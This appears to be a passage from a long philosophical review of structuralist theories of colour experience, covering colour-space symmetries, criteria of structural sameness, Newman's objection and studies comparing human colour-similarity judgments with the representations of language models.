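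An irregular solid usually has only finitely many linear automorphisms, because a linear map of the solid onto itself has to reproduce every bump. But some irregularities still leave infinitely many. *Exploring the role of structuralist methodology in the neuroscience of consciousness* describes the usual schematic picture of colour as a cone, with brightness running upwards, saturation outwards from the centre and hue around it. If the cone is round, turning it about its axis exchanges hues without changing any distance. If it is twice as wide from red to green as from yellow to blue, only four isometries remain, but linear maps can still carry any hue on the edge to any other because they can undo the stretch. The linear criterion is least useful in a large network, where irregular distances don't help to tell colours apart if there are few enough colours for a linear map to shuffle their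 labels freely.

The topological result holds in full for irregular colour solids, because the region used for stirring can bend to stay inside the solid. Any two interior colours therefore remain interchangeable, so no colour solid meets Kleiner's condition under the topological criterion.

Meeting the condition may also achieve less than structuralists want. Suppose Ann's colour space is the ellipsoid except that it bulges 1% further towards red, and Ben's bulges 1% further towards blue-green. Neither space has an automorphism that exchanges red with blue-green. But the two spaces are mirror images, so an isometry maps one onto the other, pairing the colour Ann sees when she looks at a tomato with the colour Ben sees when he looks at something blue-green. A structuralist who insists on exact sameness has to conclude that a tomato looks to Ben the way blue-green things look to Ann. A tiny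 difference in shape therefore produces an inverted spectrum, in which one person's colour experiences are systematically exchanged relative to another's.

The inversion would show in Ben's behaviour, since he could distinguish slightly more blue-greens than reds, but the differences could be so subtle that nobody knows whether an inversion has occurred. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inverted Qualia* point out that "detectable" means detectable in principle. They credit the philosopher Bernard Harrison with first using asymmetries to argue against undetectable inversion, in 1967. A structuralist can avoid the abrupt verdict by saying that experiences are only more or less alike. Ann's red is then almost as much like Ben's red as like his blue-green. That is hardly what people mean when they ask whether a tomato looks the same to both.

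### Individuating whole spaces

If a colour space has automorphisms, structuralists can stop claiming that each quality has its own place and apply their view to the whole space. Lyre holds that colour spaces with the same structure are identical. On this view, if Ben's space is a perfect ellipsoid, someone who describes a second Ben whose reds and blue-greens have changed places is describing the same possibility again. Fink and colleagues already accept that individuation by structure leads to holism, so the reply fits their view well.

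The reply also avoids a contradiction. Red and blue-green should be alike in character because they have the same structural role in the ellipsoid, yet they are very unlike because they lie 4 units apart. Someone who individuates whole spaces can still count two qualities, since nothing is 4 units away from itself. The structure requires two opposite positions but doesn't determine which of them is red.

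But structuralists then lose the claim they started with. According to *How-tests for consciousness and direct neurophenomenal structuralism*, a specific shade of red is what it is because of how dissimilar it is to every other shade. In the ellipsoid, red and blue-green have the same set of distances to all other colours, so those distances can't be what makes an experience one of red. Comparisons between systems also become coarser. If a machine had exactly the same ellipsoid as Ann, a structuralist could say that its colour experience as a whole was like hers, if it had any, but there would be no fact about whether its experience of a tomato was like her red or her blue-green.

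Looser criteria make it harder to tell qualities apart by structure. Under the exact-distance, scale and rank-order criteria, a colour in the ellipsoid has at most eight possible counterparts. Under the linear criterion, a vivid red could correspond to any colour on the surface, and under the topological criterion, a pale red could correspond to any colour in the interior.

### Leaving some qualities undetermined

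Kleiner distinguishes structural from structuralist approaches, which offers a way to keep the mathematics without this problem. A structural approach uses mathematical spaces to describe experience, and a structuralist approach adds that an experience's place in such a space makes it the experience it is. Only the structuralist approach needs a space without automorphisms. Someone who takes a structural approach can say that red and blue-green differ in some intrinsic or private way, and can treat an automorphism as a sign that structure leaves something out. On this view, even a set of qualities with no relations between them counts as a mathematical structure, though a structuralist could not use it.

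For many scientific purposes, it doesn't matter if structure can't tell one quality from another. Kleiner reports that David Chalmers has proposed a weak methodological structuralism, which puts structural properties at the centre of the science of consciousness without requiring structure to determine everything. The mathematics used by Lee-Youngzie and colleagues describes qualities only by their relations, so whatever follows from one quality's place holds for any other quality in the same place.

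Accepting an intrinsic difference is a much bigger problem for a philosophical structuralist. If such a difference separates red from blue-green, the intrinsicalist was right about at least one feature of experience, and it is hard to see why intrinsic natures should matter only where a space happens to be symmetrical. A small bulge towards red would give red and blue-green different structural roles, but it would not remove whatever intrinsic natures they had before. Lyre therefore resists positing an intrinsic difference. He concedes that structuralism can't rule out the bare metaphysical possibility that qualities have identities independent of everything they do, but he thinks such identities explain nothing and only restate the problem of consciousness.

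### Adding relations until the automorphisms disappear

Structuralists would give up the least by finding more structure. An added relation can remove automorphisms but never create one, because a mapping that preserves the richer structure also preserves the original. Kleiner suggests that valence, how pleasant or unpleasant an experience is, might remove symmetries that remain in colour space. Suppose that each colour's pleasantness is $x+y+z$ in the ellipsoid, so that it rises towards white, red and yellow. Each of the seven automorphisms other than the identity reverses at least one axis, so each changes how pleasant some colours are. Adding this one relation therefore removes all seven under the isometry, scale and rank-order criteria.

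Under the two looser criteria, linear and topological, pleasantness alone is not enough, and a structuralist has to add more relations to rule out every automorphism except the identity. In the ball that corresponds to the ellipsoid, pleasantness rises in one direction, and any rotation about that direction preserves it, so infinitely many linear automorphisms remain. A second relation of this kind, rising in a different direction, leaves only the identity and one reflection, and a third is needed to remove the reflection. A topological automorphism can still rearrange the colours within each layer of equal pleasantness. With two such relations, it can still move colours along the lines on which both stay constant, so three are again needed to leave only the identity.

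Lyre's own additions come mainly from the other senses. Dark objects absorb heat better than light ones, so exchanging dark colours with light ones would conflict with how warm things feel. In the ellipsoid, this removes the four automorphisms that exchange white with black. It doesn't remove the exchange of red with blue-green, which doesn't change lightness. Lyre claims more broadly that the senses overlap in so many ways that no inversion of a single sense could fit the rest. Whether this is true of every pair of colours is an empirical question. The reply also makes colour experience depend on having other senses. If a link with warmth separated light from dark, someone who could not feel warmth would have different colour experiences, and so would a machine that received only images.

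Relations to action could do more to distinguish qualities. Paßler and Doerig argue that a neural structure can underlie the structure of experience only if it shapes behaviour, such as similarity judgments, in a way that preserves the structure. They reason that scientists know quality spaces only through behaviour, so a neural structure without this influence could match a quality space by accident. But this requirement does not rule out the automorphisms, because if a person's judgments depend only on the distances between colours, a mapping that preserves all the distances also preserves all the judgments.

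Linking each colour to its own response, such as a particular word, would remove every automorphism except the identity, under any criterion. But a device that lit a different lamp for each of a hundred colours would then individuate all of them, even if its internal states were equally far apart. The similarities between colours would no longer help to individuate them, and structuralism would become a version of functionalism.

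Structure could also include relations to the things people see. The psychologist Stephen Palmer argued that if colour space has symmetries, colour experience could change in ways that no functional test would reveal. *An externalist approach to understanding color experience* (1999) replies that his argument assumes that what an experience is like depends only on what is inside the subject. If it also depends on the surfaces the subject sees, red and blue-green can differ because tomatoes are red, however symmetrical the space is. But a structuralist who accepts this has given up the claim that relations to other experiences fix what an experience is like.

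Adding valence and links between the senses to the structure preserves that claim, since both are features of experience, but makes it less stable. People differ in which colours they like, and their tastes change. If pleasantness is part of the structure, a holist has to say that someone who comes to dislike red thereby experiences every colour differently.

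## Which relations are part of experience

Pleasantness, warmth and links to action can all help to tell colours apart, but a structuralist can use only relations that belong to experience, and so needs a rule for identifying them. The same rule might settle which criterion of sameness is right, because each criterion preserves some relations and ignores others. If people experience ratios between colour differences, a criterion that ignores ratios leaves out part of their experience. If they experience only an order, a criterion that preserves ratios treats identical experiences as different.

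### Newman's objection

In *The Analysis of Matter*, Bertrand Russell argued that we know only the structure of the external world. Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, replied that we would then know almost nothing about it. If we know only that some relation gives the world a certain structure, we know only how many things there are, because any collection of the right size has a relation with that structure.

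Three items are enough to show why. Suppose that red and orange differ by 1, orange and green by 3, and red and green by 3.5. We can pair a coin with red, a key with orange and a stamp with green, and define the "distance" between any two of these objects as the difference between the colours paired with them. The coin and the key are then 1 apart, the key and the stamp 3, and the coin and the stamp 3.5, wherever the objects are.

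The general theorem works in the same way. If a collection $C$ has as many members as a structure $W$ has items, some one-to-one mapping $\varphi$ pairs them off. For any relation $R_W$ in the structure, we can define a relation on $C$ by

$$R_C(x,y) \iff R_W(\varphi(x),\varphi(y)),$$

and $\varphi$ is then an isomorphism. A stricter criterion of sameness gives no protection, since the coin, the key and the stamp match the colours in every distance. The theorem by Kornblith and colleagues about wide networks has a similar effect, except that there the freedom lies in choosing the map rather than the relation.

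In *The Newman Problem of Consciousness Science*, Kleiner (2024) traces the problem to what people usually mean when they say something has a structure. They require the items to exist in the world but don't require the relation to correspond to anything there. In mathematics, a two-place relation is just a set of ordered pairs, and one can always write down such a set.

People can show which relation they mean by pointing to an example, such as the similarity you notice between two patches of paint. Kleiner argues that pointing fails with other systems, because animals have no suitable language and language models don't use language as people do. A model might use the word "similar" correctly about paint without the word referring to any relation among its own experiences, if it has any. Integrated information theory has the same problem. Its algorithm gives a mathematical structure for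 any system, and the theory identifies this structure with the system's experience, but according to Kleiner it doesn't specify which felt relations the structure describes. Unless those relations are specified, the claim about structure is true of any system with the right number of experienced qualities.

### Natural relations

Most replies to Newman count only some relations. Lyre follows Russell's own answer. According to Kleiner, Lyre holds that we can refer directly to certain relations in space and time because the sense organs carry them over from the world into the brain. This helps explain how a brain can represent its surroundings, but it helps less with colour experience, because the similarity between red and orange is not a relation in space or time.

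Rudolf Carnap faced this problem in his 1928 book, usually called the *Aufbau*, which describes experiences entirely by how similar they are to one another. He hoped eventually to avoid mentioning even similarity and say only that some relation with the right structure exists. *From the Aufbau* recounts that he noticed this would make the description trivial, so he required the relation to be "founded", meaning roughly that it is natural and that people can experience it. Carnap called foundedness a concept of logic. According to *Rudolf Carnap and David Lewis on Metaphysics*, it is also close to the philosopher David Lewis's idea that some properties are more natural than others.

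In *Phenomenal Structuralism*, Chalmers (2012) applies this reply to experience. Suppose a structuralist describes colour experiences by their positions along three dimensions. If any way of assigning numbers to experiences counts as a dimension, the description fits any set of experiences that isn't too large. Chalmers therefore suggests requiring the dimensions to correspond to natural or fundamental features of experience.

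Chalmers doubts that a description of this kind can be both structural and complete. Naming the dimensions redness, blueness and brightness relies on notions that are not structural. Calling them only dimensions of experience seems to leave open whether the experience is of colour, since sounds spread across a two-dimensional field might fit the description equally well. Chalmers thinks a consistent structuralist should choose the description without names and deny that it leaves anything out.

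Kleiner has several objections to relying on naturalness. What scientists count as natural may change, and recognising a natural relation may take knowledge that isn't structural. Relying on naturalness also assumes that mathematical relations already exist in the world, whereas Kleiner regards mathematics as a language for describing experience. A more practical difficulty for choosing between criteria is that calling some relations natural doesn't tell us how to find out whether "twice as dissimilar as" is one of them.

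### Kleiner and Ludwig's definition

Kleiner and Ludwig propose a test that ties each relation to something a person experiences. They argue that earlier researchers in effect attributed a structure to experience whenever the structure's items were experienced qualities and its axioms held. Under that condition, anyone can redefine the structure at will. If $d$ is a legitimate set of distances between colours, so is $2d$. One can even assign each colour $a$ an arbitrary positive number $f(a)$ and replace $d(a,b)$ with $(f(a)+f(b))\,d(a,b)$, provided one adjusts the axioms to suit.

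Their own definition uses variations, which are changes from one experience to another. An aspect is any feature of an experience, such as the redness of a patch or the similarity between two patches. A variation $v$ pairs aspects of the experience before the change with aspects of the experience after it, though some may disappear. Let $S$ be a relation, and let $a$ be an aspect that an experience has in virtue of certain items, as a felt similarity requires the colours that are similar. Then $a$ corresponds to $S$ if, for every variation and all items that $S$ relates,

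$$v \text{ changes } a \iff v \text{ fails to preserve } S.$$

A mathematical structure belongs to experience if its items are aspects of experience and each of its relations has a corresponding aspect.

Suppose someone sees an orange reference chip with a green chip on its left and a red one on its right. Green looks less like orange than red does. If the green chip becomes turquoise and the red one yellow, the left chip still looks less like orange than the right one does, so the relation and the experience of it are both preserved. If green and red change places, neither is preserved. Kleiner and Ludwig prove that every variation preserves the relation exactly when it preserves the experience of it, so "less similar to the reference than" passes the test.

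Kleiner and Ludwig's proof is short because they define the relation as holding exactly when the person experiences one colour as less similar. It therefore shows only that if people experience relative similarity, an order is part of the structure of their experience. We need evidence to tell whether people do experience it and, as Kleiner and Ludwig say, whether the order is transitive. The person in the example sees the colour chips together, so the example fits Fleming and Shea's modest hypothesis that people experience similarities only between things that are present. A structuralist who claims that the whole colour space shapes every colour experience needs further evidence.

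### Order, ratios and absolute sizes

Kleiner and Ludwig don't discuss the five criteria of sameness, so what their definition implies for each has to be inferred. The rank-order criterion comes closest to passing. Their result covers comparisons with a common reference, such as whether red or green is more like orange, but the criterion also compares pairs that have no colour in common. Comparisons with a common colour sometimes settle the rest. In the ranking of the four shades from the earlier table (AB, AC, BC, CD, BD, AD), each pair shares a shade with the next, so the whole order follows if the comparisons are transitive. But if two similar reds are far from two similar greens, no such chain shows whether the two reds differ more than the two greens. People would have to experience that comparison directly, or experimenters would have to add the colours in between.

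In a 2023 preprint of the same paper, Kleiner and Ludwig go further and argue that experience has no metric structure. A metric assigns a real number to each pair of colours, so real numbers would have to be among the aspects of experience. Mathematicians construct real numbers from infinite sequences of fractions, and nothing in seeing colours seems to correspond to those sequences. A metric that uses only whole numbers, such as a count of steps, avoids this problem. But people would then have to experience two colours as a particular number of steps apart, and Kleiner and Ludwig doubt that anyone does. The published version gives only order and topology as examples.

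Kleiner argues in *Three Comments* that the distances in well-known quality spaces come partly from something other than experience. Clark's method stays close to experience when it collects comparisons of similarity, but it then places the qualities in a Euclidean space, which adds infinitely many points that correspond to no quality anyone has tested. Kleiner finds no reason for this step except mathematical convenience. Rosenthal's distances count just-noticeable steps, so they may contain no information beyond the steps themselves and which qualities are neighbours. The steps also depend on which changes in the stimulus the experimenter treats as continuous. When Kleiner raised this, Rosenthal answered that physical reality settles which changes are continuous.

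If the argument about real numbers excluded ratios from experience, it would also exclude them from lengths. A rod is not a sequence of fractions, but one rod can be twice as long as another. We can state this fact without numbers by saying that two copies of the shorter rod, laid end to end, match the longer one. The scale criterion likewise requires an aspect of experience that changes when the ratio between two differences changes and otherwise stays the same, which doesn't require anyone to experience numbers.

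Suppose someone sees three greys of lightness 40, 50 and 62 on an evenly spaced scale. The upper difference is 1.2 times the lower one. If the greys change to 60, 65 and 71, the ratio is still 1.2. If they change instead to 40, 50 and 70, the ratio rises to 2, although the upper difference is still the larger one. Ratios are part of experience if something about how the differences compare stays the same after the first change but not after the second.

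Most people would probably notice that the upper difference had become much larger than the lower one. But it could still look "much larger" after many changes of ratio, and the definition requires an aspect that varies exactly with the ratio. Equality of differences is a better candidate, since a grey can look midway between two others and people can set midpoints when experimenters ask them to. Equal differences can then determine other ratios, as in the earlier argument from midpoints, so a structuralist could keep the scale criterion without claiming that people experience every ratio. However, an order of differences already includes equality, because two differences are equal when neither is greater. This defence also works only if small differences add up and people set midpoints consistently, and the colour experiments described earlier raise doubts about both.

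An experience that corresponds to absolute size is harder to find. If greys of 45, 50 and 55 become 40, 50 and 60, the contrast visibly increases. A defender of exact distances can say that people experience amounts of difference, and that the amount has doubled. Kleiner allows for a similar view in the paper on Newman, where the example of a structural claim is a colour space whose numbers stand for experienced degrees of similarity. But a person can notice the increase in contrast by comparing the new differences with the old ones, so the greys example supports order or ratios just as well.

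In the crucial case, every difference doubles, including remembered ones. No variation in Kleiner and Ludwig's sense can produce this, because a variation leads from one experience to another that the same person could have. So their definition can't show whether all of Ben's colour differences are half the size of Ann's.

### Weighted mixtures and neighbourhoods

The linear criterion preserves weighted mixtures, such as a colour a third of the way from red to yellow. People seem to experience some mixtures, since orange looks both reddish and yellowish. But colour-matching experiments measure mixtures of lights, and red and green lights can combine to match a yellow that looks neither reddish nor greenish. So the linear laws of matching don't show that experience has a linear structure. For experience to have that structure, some aspect of it would have to track exactly how much of each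 colour a person sees in a mixture.

For topology, Kleiner and Ludwig found a suitable aspect in the unity of visual regions, but this concerns positions, and it is hard to find an aspect for colours. Their definition requires each closed set to have its own aspect. The set of reddish colours has one, namely looking reddish. But the union of any two closed sets is also closed, so if a narrow range of reds and a narrow range of blues are both closed, their union needs its own aspect too. No aspect of experience seems to belong to exactly those colours.

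A structuralist might instead treat continuity as a single experienced relation, such as the way the colours of a sunset shade into one another. We do seem to experience this shading. But a gradient on a screen can look smooth even though it consists of many tiny steps, so an experience of smoothness may not show that the experienced colours form a continuum.

### Where the definition cannot decide

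Kleiner and Ludwig call two structures incompatible if some mapping is an automorphism of one but not of the other, and they prove that no aspect can correspond to two incompatible structures. This rules out many conflicts, but not those between exact distances, ratios and order, because all three have the same automorphisms on a finite set of colours. Evidence to decide between them has to come from variations that replace some colours with others, as with the greys.

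Kleiner describes another limit that seems to threaten structuralism directly. Structuralists need a structure whose only automorphism is the identity, but Kleiner argues that no aspect can correspond to a single relation with that property. If so, similarity alone could never be enough, however irregular colour space was. Structuralists would need several relations that each have other automorphisms but share only the identity.

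This argument seems to conflict with Kleiner and Ludwig's example. Suppose someone ranks a finite set of colours by their similarity to orange, without ties. Only the identity preserves this ranking, yet Kleiner and Ludwig's proof applies to it. The proof depends on whether a variation preserves the relation for the particular colours involved, whereas Kleiner's argument depends only on whether a mapping preserves it for all colours at once. A single relation can therefore be part of experience under the definition above even if its only automorphism is the identity.

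### Unique hues and the rule of combination

The isometry, scale and rank-order criteria all assume that similarity is the only relation that matters. Aldé (2025) denies this in *Two geometric arguments against similarity structuralism*, arguing that similarity can't account for features of colour experience that scientists and philosophers widely accept. Aldé doesn't rely on the intuition that structure leaves out the intrinsic character of experience, which critics of structuralism often appeal to and many structuralists distrust.

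One of the two arguments is about the unique hues, red, green, yellow and blue. *Basic Sensible Qualities and the Structure of Appearance* quotes the philosopher C. L. Hardin, who follows the physiologist Ewald Hering in explaining that these four appear to contain no other hue. Orange, purple, lime and turquoise each appear to be a blend of two of them.

It is hard to see how facts about similarity could make some hues pure and others mixed. Orange, which Clark describes as a reddish yellow, is as similar to red as to yellow. But some shade of red is also as similar to orange as to purple, and nobody describes it as an orangish purple. If hues formed a perfect circle, a rotation could move red to orange's position without changing any of the distances between hues. In an irregular space, red and orange each have their own pattern of distances to other hues, but neither pattern determines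 which of the two is pure.

Aldé's other argument is about the rule for how the six pure colours (the four unique hues, plus black and white) combine to form all the others. On Hering's account, red combines with yellow to give orange and with blue to give purple, but no colour looks both reddish and greenish, or both yellowish and bluish. Black and white, however, combine to give grey.

Distances in the colour solid don't seem to explain this rule. In the ellipsoid described earlier, mid-grey lies halfway between white and black, and also halfway between red and blue-green, but it looks like a mixture of white and black only. If the solid were a ball, a quarter-turn could move red and blue-green to where white and black had been, without moving mid-grey or changing any distance. The turn would preserve all the similarities but break the rule of combination. The ellipsoid's white–black axis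 is longer than the others, but it's unclear why greater length should allow the colours at its ends to mix.

A structuralist can reject these claims about colour, though Aldé considers and rejects criticisms of this kind. Arstila separates the division between unique and mixed hues from the similarity structure of colour space, concludes that philosophers have no good reason to believe in the division, and sketches an explanation of why it seems plausible. If Arstila is right, the argument from unique hues loses its premise. A structuralist who relies on this has to explain, without appealing to a real difference in their composition, why people find orange mixed and red pure.

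The alternative is to accept the claims and add more relations. *Unique Hues* notes that some representations of colour use the unique hues as basic dimensions, and Chalmers thinks dimensions capture the special status of these hues more easily than similarity does. Suppose one dimension runs from green to red and another from blue to yellow. Red is then a unique hue because its value on the blue–yellow dimension is zero, whereas orange has a positive value on both dimensions.

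Unless the dimensions have names, however, they don't determine which unique hue is which. Chalmers points out that red and blue can both have the coordinates $(1,0,1)$, depending on which dimension comes first. The dimensions also don't yield the rule of combination. Red and green lie at opposite ends of one dimension, which might explain why they can't mix, but black and white also lie at opposite ends of a dimension, and they do mix.

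A structuralist could capture the rule by adding a relation of containing, so that orange contains red and grey contains white, but grey doesn't contain red. This relation plausibly passes Kleiner and Ludwig's test, because an orange patch stops looking reddish when it turns yellow. The structuralist could still hold that relations to other experiences fix what an experience is like, and would give up only the claim Aldé attacks, that all these relations are similarities.

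The rule for which pure colours can mix is not enough by itself to distinguish each colour from the others. It has 16 automorphisms, because red can swap with green, yellow with blue, black with white, and the red-green pair with the yellow-blue pair, in any combination. But the rule does distinguish the hues from black and white, which distances in a round ball do not.

If containing is part of the structure, even an isometry isn't enough for sameness unless it also preserves containing. A machine could then reproduce every difference between human colour experiences without sharing the human division into pure and mixed colours.

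This reply also helps intrinsicalists. *Basic Sensible Qualities and the Structure of Appearance* describes a view that explains how colours appear to be related by how the basic qualities make up the others. Orange would then be similar to red because it contains red, and the basic qualities would seem to need natures of their own before anything could contain them. A structuralist has to answer that red is nothing more than its place in the system of similarities and mixtures.

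### Whether a mapping can explain experience

Neurophenomenal structuralists also need to link the relations within experience to the brain, which they do with a mapping that preserves structure. In *Three Comments*, Kleiner argues that such a mapping can't explain the structure on either side, because it presupposes both. If researchers know only one of the structures, they can define the other so that the mapping preserves it, as with the coin, the key and the stamp. They therefore have to establish the structures of colour experience and neural activity separately before asking whether a mapping preserves them.

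Kleiner's more fundamental objection is that the mapping pairs points with points and doesn't produce one structure from another. Many accounts of scientific explanation require information about what would have happened if things had been different. If we know only that a mapping links colours with patterns of activity in V4, we can't infer how the colours would look if the activity changed.

Kleiner compares the brain to a computer running a game. The code determines what appears on the screen, but nothing in the code resembles the scene's structure. A brain process might likewise determine the structure of an experience without having that structure itself. Integrated information theory makes this kind of claim, since its algorithm does not preserve the physical system's structure. The theory would be false if experience and the physical world had to be related by a structure-preserving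 mapping.

Structuralists can reply that the mapping is useful even if it doesn't explain why colours look as they do. Fink and colleagues use it mainly to search for the neural basis of experience, and it can give them a reason to reject V1 as a candidate. Researchers must measure both structures first, but this is not a problem for the search, which aims to find the brain area whose structure matches that of experience.

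Structuralists could also give a more ambitious answer, which goes beyond what Fink and colleagues claim. They could propose a law instead of a mapping. Let $N_x$ be the neural response to a colour $x$, $d$ a measure of distance between neural responses, and $D$ the felt dissimilarity between two colours. The law might be

$$D(x,y)=g\bigl(d(N_x,N_y)\bigr),$$

where $g$ is a fixed increasing function. If a drug moved the response to orange closer to the response to yellow and changed nothing else, the law would predict that orange would look more like yellow. It therefore provides the information about other possible situations that Kleiner finds missing. Kleiner could accept a law of this kind as one theory among others, since he thinks researchers have to build theories linking the brain to the structure of experience one at a time.

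How much the law predicts depends on the criterion of sameness. If structuralists say only that $g$ is increasing, the law predicts the order of felt differences. If they say that $g$ multiplies every distance by the same number, the law also predicts the ratios of those differences, so an experiment could refute it in more ways. In either case, researchers have to choose the measure of neural distance before they see the results, because they could make almost any result fit by defining it afterwards, just as one can define distances between a coin, a key and a stamp.

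## Colour judgments of language models under two criteria

Researchers who compare a machine's colour judgments with a person's also have to choose a measure, and the choice can change which machine appears closer to people. An early study, *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences* (Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 2024), compared people's colour judgments with those of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two language models from OpenAI. Both models are now long out of date, but the study is still a clear example of two tests ranking the same systems differently.

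The human judgments came from 426 people with typical colour vision ("colour-neurotypical" participants) and 257 with red–green colour blindness ("colour-atypical" participants). They saw pairs of colours from a set of 93 and rated each pair from 0 (very similar) to 7 (very different). The researchers averaged the ratings within each group to get one matrix of 4,278 pairs per group.

The language models received each colour only as a hex code, such as #FF0000 for pure red, which gives the amounts of red, green and blue light that a screen should emit. The prompt told the model that people had described pairs of colours by their hex codes, and asked only for a dissimilarity rating from 0 to 7. Because the models' answers varied at random, the researchers averaged five ratings for each pair. They also calculated two matrices without a language model. One used the straight-line distance between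 the amounts of red, green and blue (RGB), and the other used a standard formula for colour differences in CIELAB (LAB).

Kawakita and colleagues then compared the matrices in two ways. They calculated Spearman's correlation, and they ran an algorithm that searches for the coupling with the smallest Gromov–Wasserstein mismatch without using the colours' labels. They made 500 attempts for each comparison and kept the coupling with the smallest mismatch. They used the labels only afterwards, to count how many of the 93 colours that coupling had paired with themselves.

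| Compared with neurotypical people | Spearman correlation | Colours paired with themselves |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% (85 of 93) |
| LAB colour space | 0.71 | 4.3% (4 of 93) |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% (11 of 93) |
| RGB colour space | 0.60 | 5.4% (5 of 93) |
| Colour-atypical people | 0.57 | 7.5% (7 of 93) |

GPT-4 ranked first under both criteria, but LAB fell from second place to last, behind GPT-3.5, with a score not far above the 1.1% expected by chance. When the algorithm mismatched GPT-3.5's colours, it tended to pair them with similar human ones, whereas its pairing for LAB bore little relation to the correct one.

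### Why LAB and GPT-3.5 change places

The reversal may be due to the change in the criterion of sameness. Spearman's correlation depends only on rank order. The Gromov–Wasserstein comparison uses the sizes of the distances, but only up to an overall scale, because the researchers had rescaled every matrix to run from 0 to 1. LAB might therefore have roughly the right order but the wrong ratios. This is plausible because people's ratings stop at 7 however different two colours look, while the LAB formula has no such limit. GPT-3.5 used the same 0-to-7 scale as the people did, which may have given it an advantage in the Gromov–Wasserstein comparison.

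However, the two tests also differ in their use of labels. The correlation compares red with red and green with green, while the matching algorithm matches the colours without labels. Separating the two factors requires testing both ranks and rescaled distances, each with and without labels. The table reports only two of these four tests. One of the missing tests would convert every matrix to ranks and then run the matching algorithm. If GPT-3.5 still beat LAB, the sizes of the distances could not be the reason.

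The matching rate is also a poor measure of whether two structures are the same up to scale. If a copy keeps the rank order of the distances but changes their ratios, the correct one-to-one pairing still gives the smallest total of squared differences, because it pairs large distances with large ones and small with small. For example, all four shades match in the copy where only $D$ moved, although that copy fails the scale criterion.

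The copy stretched fourfold has a Spearman correlation of 0.89 with the original, but its matching rate is 50%. The one-to-one pairing with the smallest mismatch swaps $B$ and $C$, because this restores the original order of all six distances, so only $A$ and $D$ match themselves.

Symmetry can lower the matching rate further. Eight evenly spaced hues on a circle fit themselves perfectly after a rotation that pairs no hue with itself, so two identical circles can have a matching rate of zero. LAB may have had a milder version of this problem. If it fits human judgments slightly better with some colours exchanged than with every colour correctly paired, the algorithm will select the wrong pairing, even though the correlation is 0.71 when the labels fix the correct one. Comparing the mismatch of the correct pairing with that of the selected one would show whether this happened.

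*Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences* (2025) runs a related check on 27 vision networks, using human judgments of 1,854 objects. It reports the matching rate for both the coupling with the smallest mismatch and the algorithm's solution that matched the most objects. With the smallest-mismatch coupling, some networks whose training included labels or captions matched far more objects than chance, up to about 20%, but no network trained on images alone did better than chance. Rank correlations did not separate the networks this way, so the choice of test matters for objects as well as colours.

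Kawakita and colleagues have good reason to match without labels, because a high correlation can hide mismatches between individual items. If items fall into groups, such as many reds and many greens, the large differences between the groups can produce a high correlation even when the order within each group is wrong. They cite a case with a correlation of 0.95 in which individual items did not match at all.

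Strictly, none of the systems in the table has the same structure as neurotypical people by the isometry, scale or rank-order criterion, since every correlation is below 1. They all do by the topological criterion, because any two sets of 93 points have the same structure by that criterion. GPT-4's 91.4% therefore shows only approximate sameness, and should be compared with a human standard. Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025) provide one in *Is my "red" your "red"?* They show that the same method can align neurotypical people's colour judgments with one another, but suggest that colour-blind people's experience has a different structure. The matrices in the 2024 study are averages over hundreds of people, so GPT-4 may match an arrangement of colours that no individual has.

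### Colour words in early language models

People's ratings and a model's ratings are both outputs. Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, instead compared LAB with the internal representations of colour words in three early language models, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. They used the 18 most common names from a survey in which 51 people named each of 330 colour chips.

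They tested for agreement in two ways. In the rank-order test, they gave each colour name the average LAB position of the chips people had called by it. They then compared the order of similarities in LAB with the order in the model, using Kendall's correlation, which, like Spearman's, depends only on order. In the linear test, they trained a linear map to predict the chips' LAB coordinates from the model's representations. The score was the share of the variation the map predicted for held-out chips, minus the share it predicted when they shuffled the coordinates among the chips.

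Both methods indicated that the models had learned something about colour from text, but they gave different pictures of how much. When BERT read the colour words in simple sentences of a fixed form, its best layer had a Kendall rank correlation of 0.24 and a linear score of 0.76. If no similarities are tied, a Kendall correlation of 0.24 means that two randomly chosen pairs of colours have the same order of similarity in BERT and in LAB about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

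The disagreement was greater when BERT received each colour word alone. Averaged over its layers, the rank correlation fell to 0.01, while the linear score was still 0.73. From the smallest version of BERT to the largest, the best rank correlation tripled from 0.08 to 0.24, but the best linear score rose only from 0.73 to 0.76.

The way Abdou and colleagues represented the chips probably explains why the linear score hardly changes. A chip has no word of its own, so they averaged the model's vectors for the names people had given it, weighted by the proportion of people who used each name. If the 18 name vectors are linearly independent, a linear map can recover these proportions from the average. A good deal about a chip's colour can be inferred from the proportions alone, since a chip that most people call blue and a few call purple must be a purplish blue. The map could therefore do equally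 well with 18 random vectors, apart from the effect of a penalty the researchers used to keep the map simple.

Shuffling the chips' coordinates doesn't test for this, because it breaks the link between the names and the colours. A better control would swap the vectors of different words, for example by giving "red" the vector for "green". Simple counts of which words appear near each colour word score between 0.70 and 0.72, which also suggests that the linear score depends more on people's naming than on how the model arranges colours. The earlier problem of having more units than colours applies here too. The rank correlation, which is low, is better evidence about the models.

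### Inside newer language models

*Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations* (Singh and Chopra, 2026) tests four newer open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. These models also receive hex codes, but the study examines the activity of every layer instead of the answers. At an intermediate layer, the colours form a circle much like the human one, but this circle breaks up in later layers. In the Qwen model, agreement with human judgments briefly recovers before fading again.

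Singh and Chopra scored each layer by Spearman's rank correlation and by Procrustes analysis. For the Procrustes analysis, they drew a flat map of each set of items and found the rotation that best fitted one map onto the other. For colour, both scores were highest at an intermediate layer. For taste, the maps fitted well, but the rank correlations were lower and less stable. Whether these models share the human structure of taste therefore depends on the test. As in Kawakita and colleagues' study, the tests differ in more than their criterion of sameness, because the flat maps leave out detail that the rank correlation includes.

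Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026), in *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, gave six models people's own descriptions of colours, from "dark green" to "garden's darkest night". They compared each layer's representations with LAB using centred kernel alignment, which equals 1 for a perfect match. For samples of 122 English descriptions, the best layers of the five text-only models scored between 0.20 and 0.26, and their last layers between 0.08 and 0.17. Scores reached between 0.31 and 0.41 for descriptions that contained a basic colour word, but no more than 0.10 for the others.

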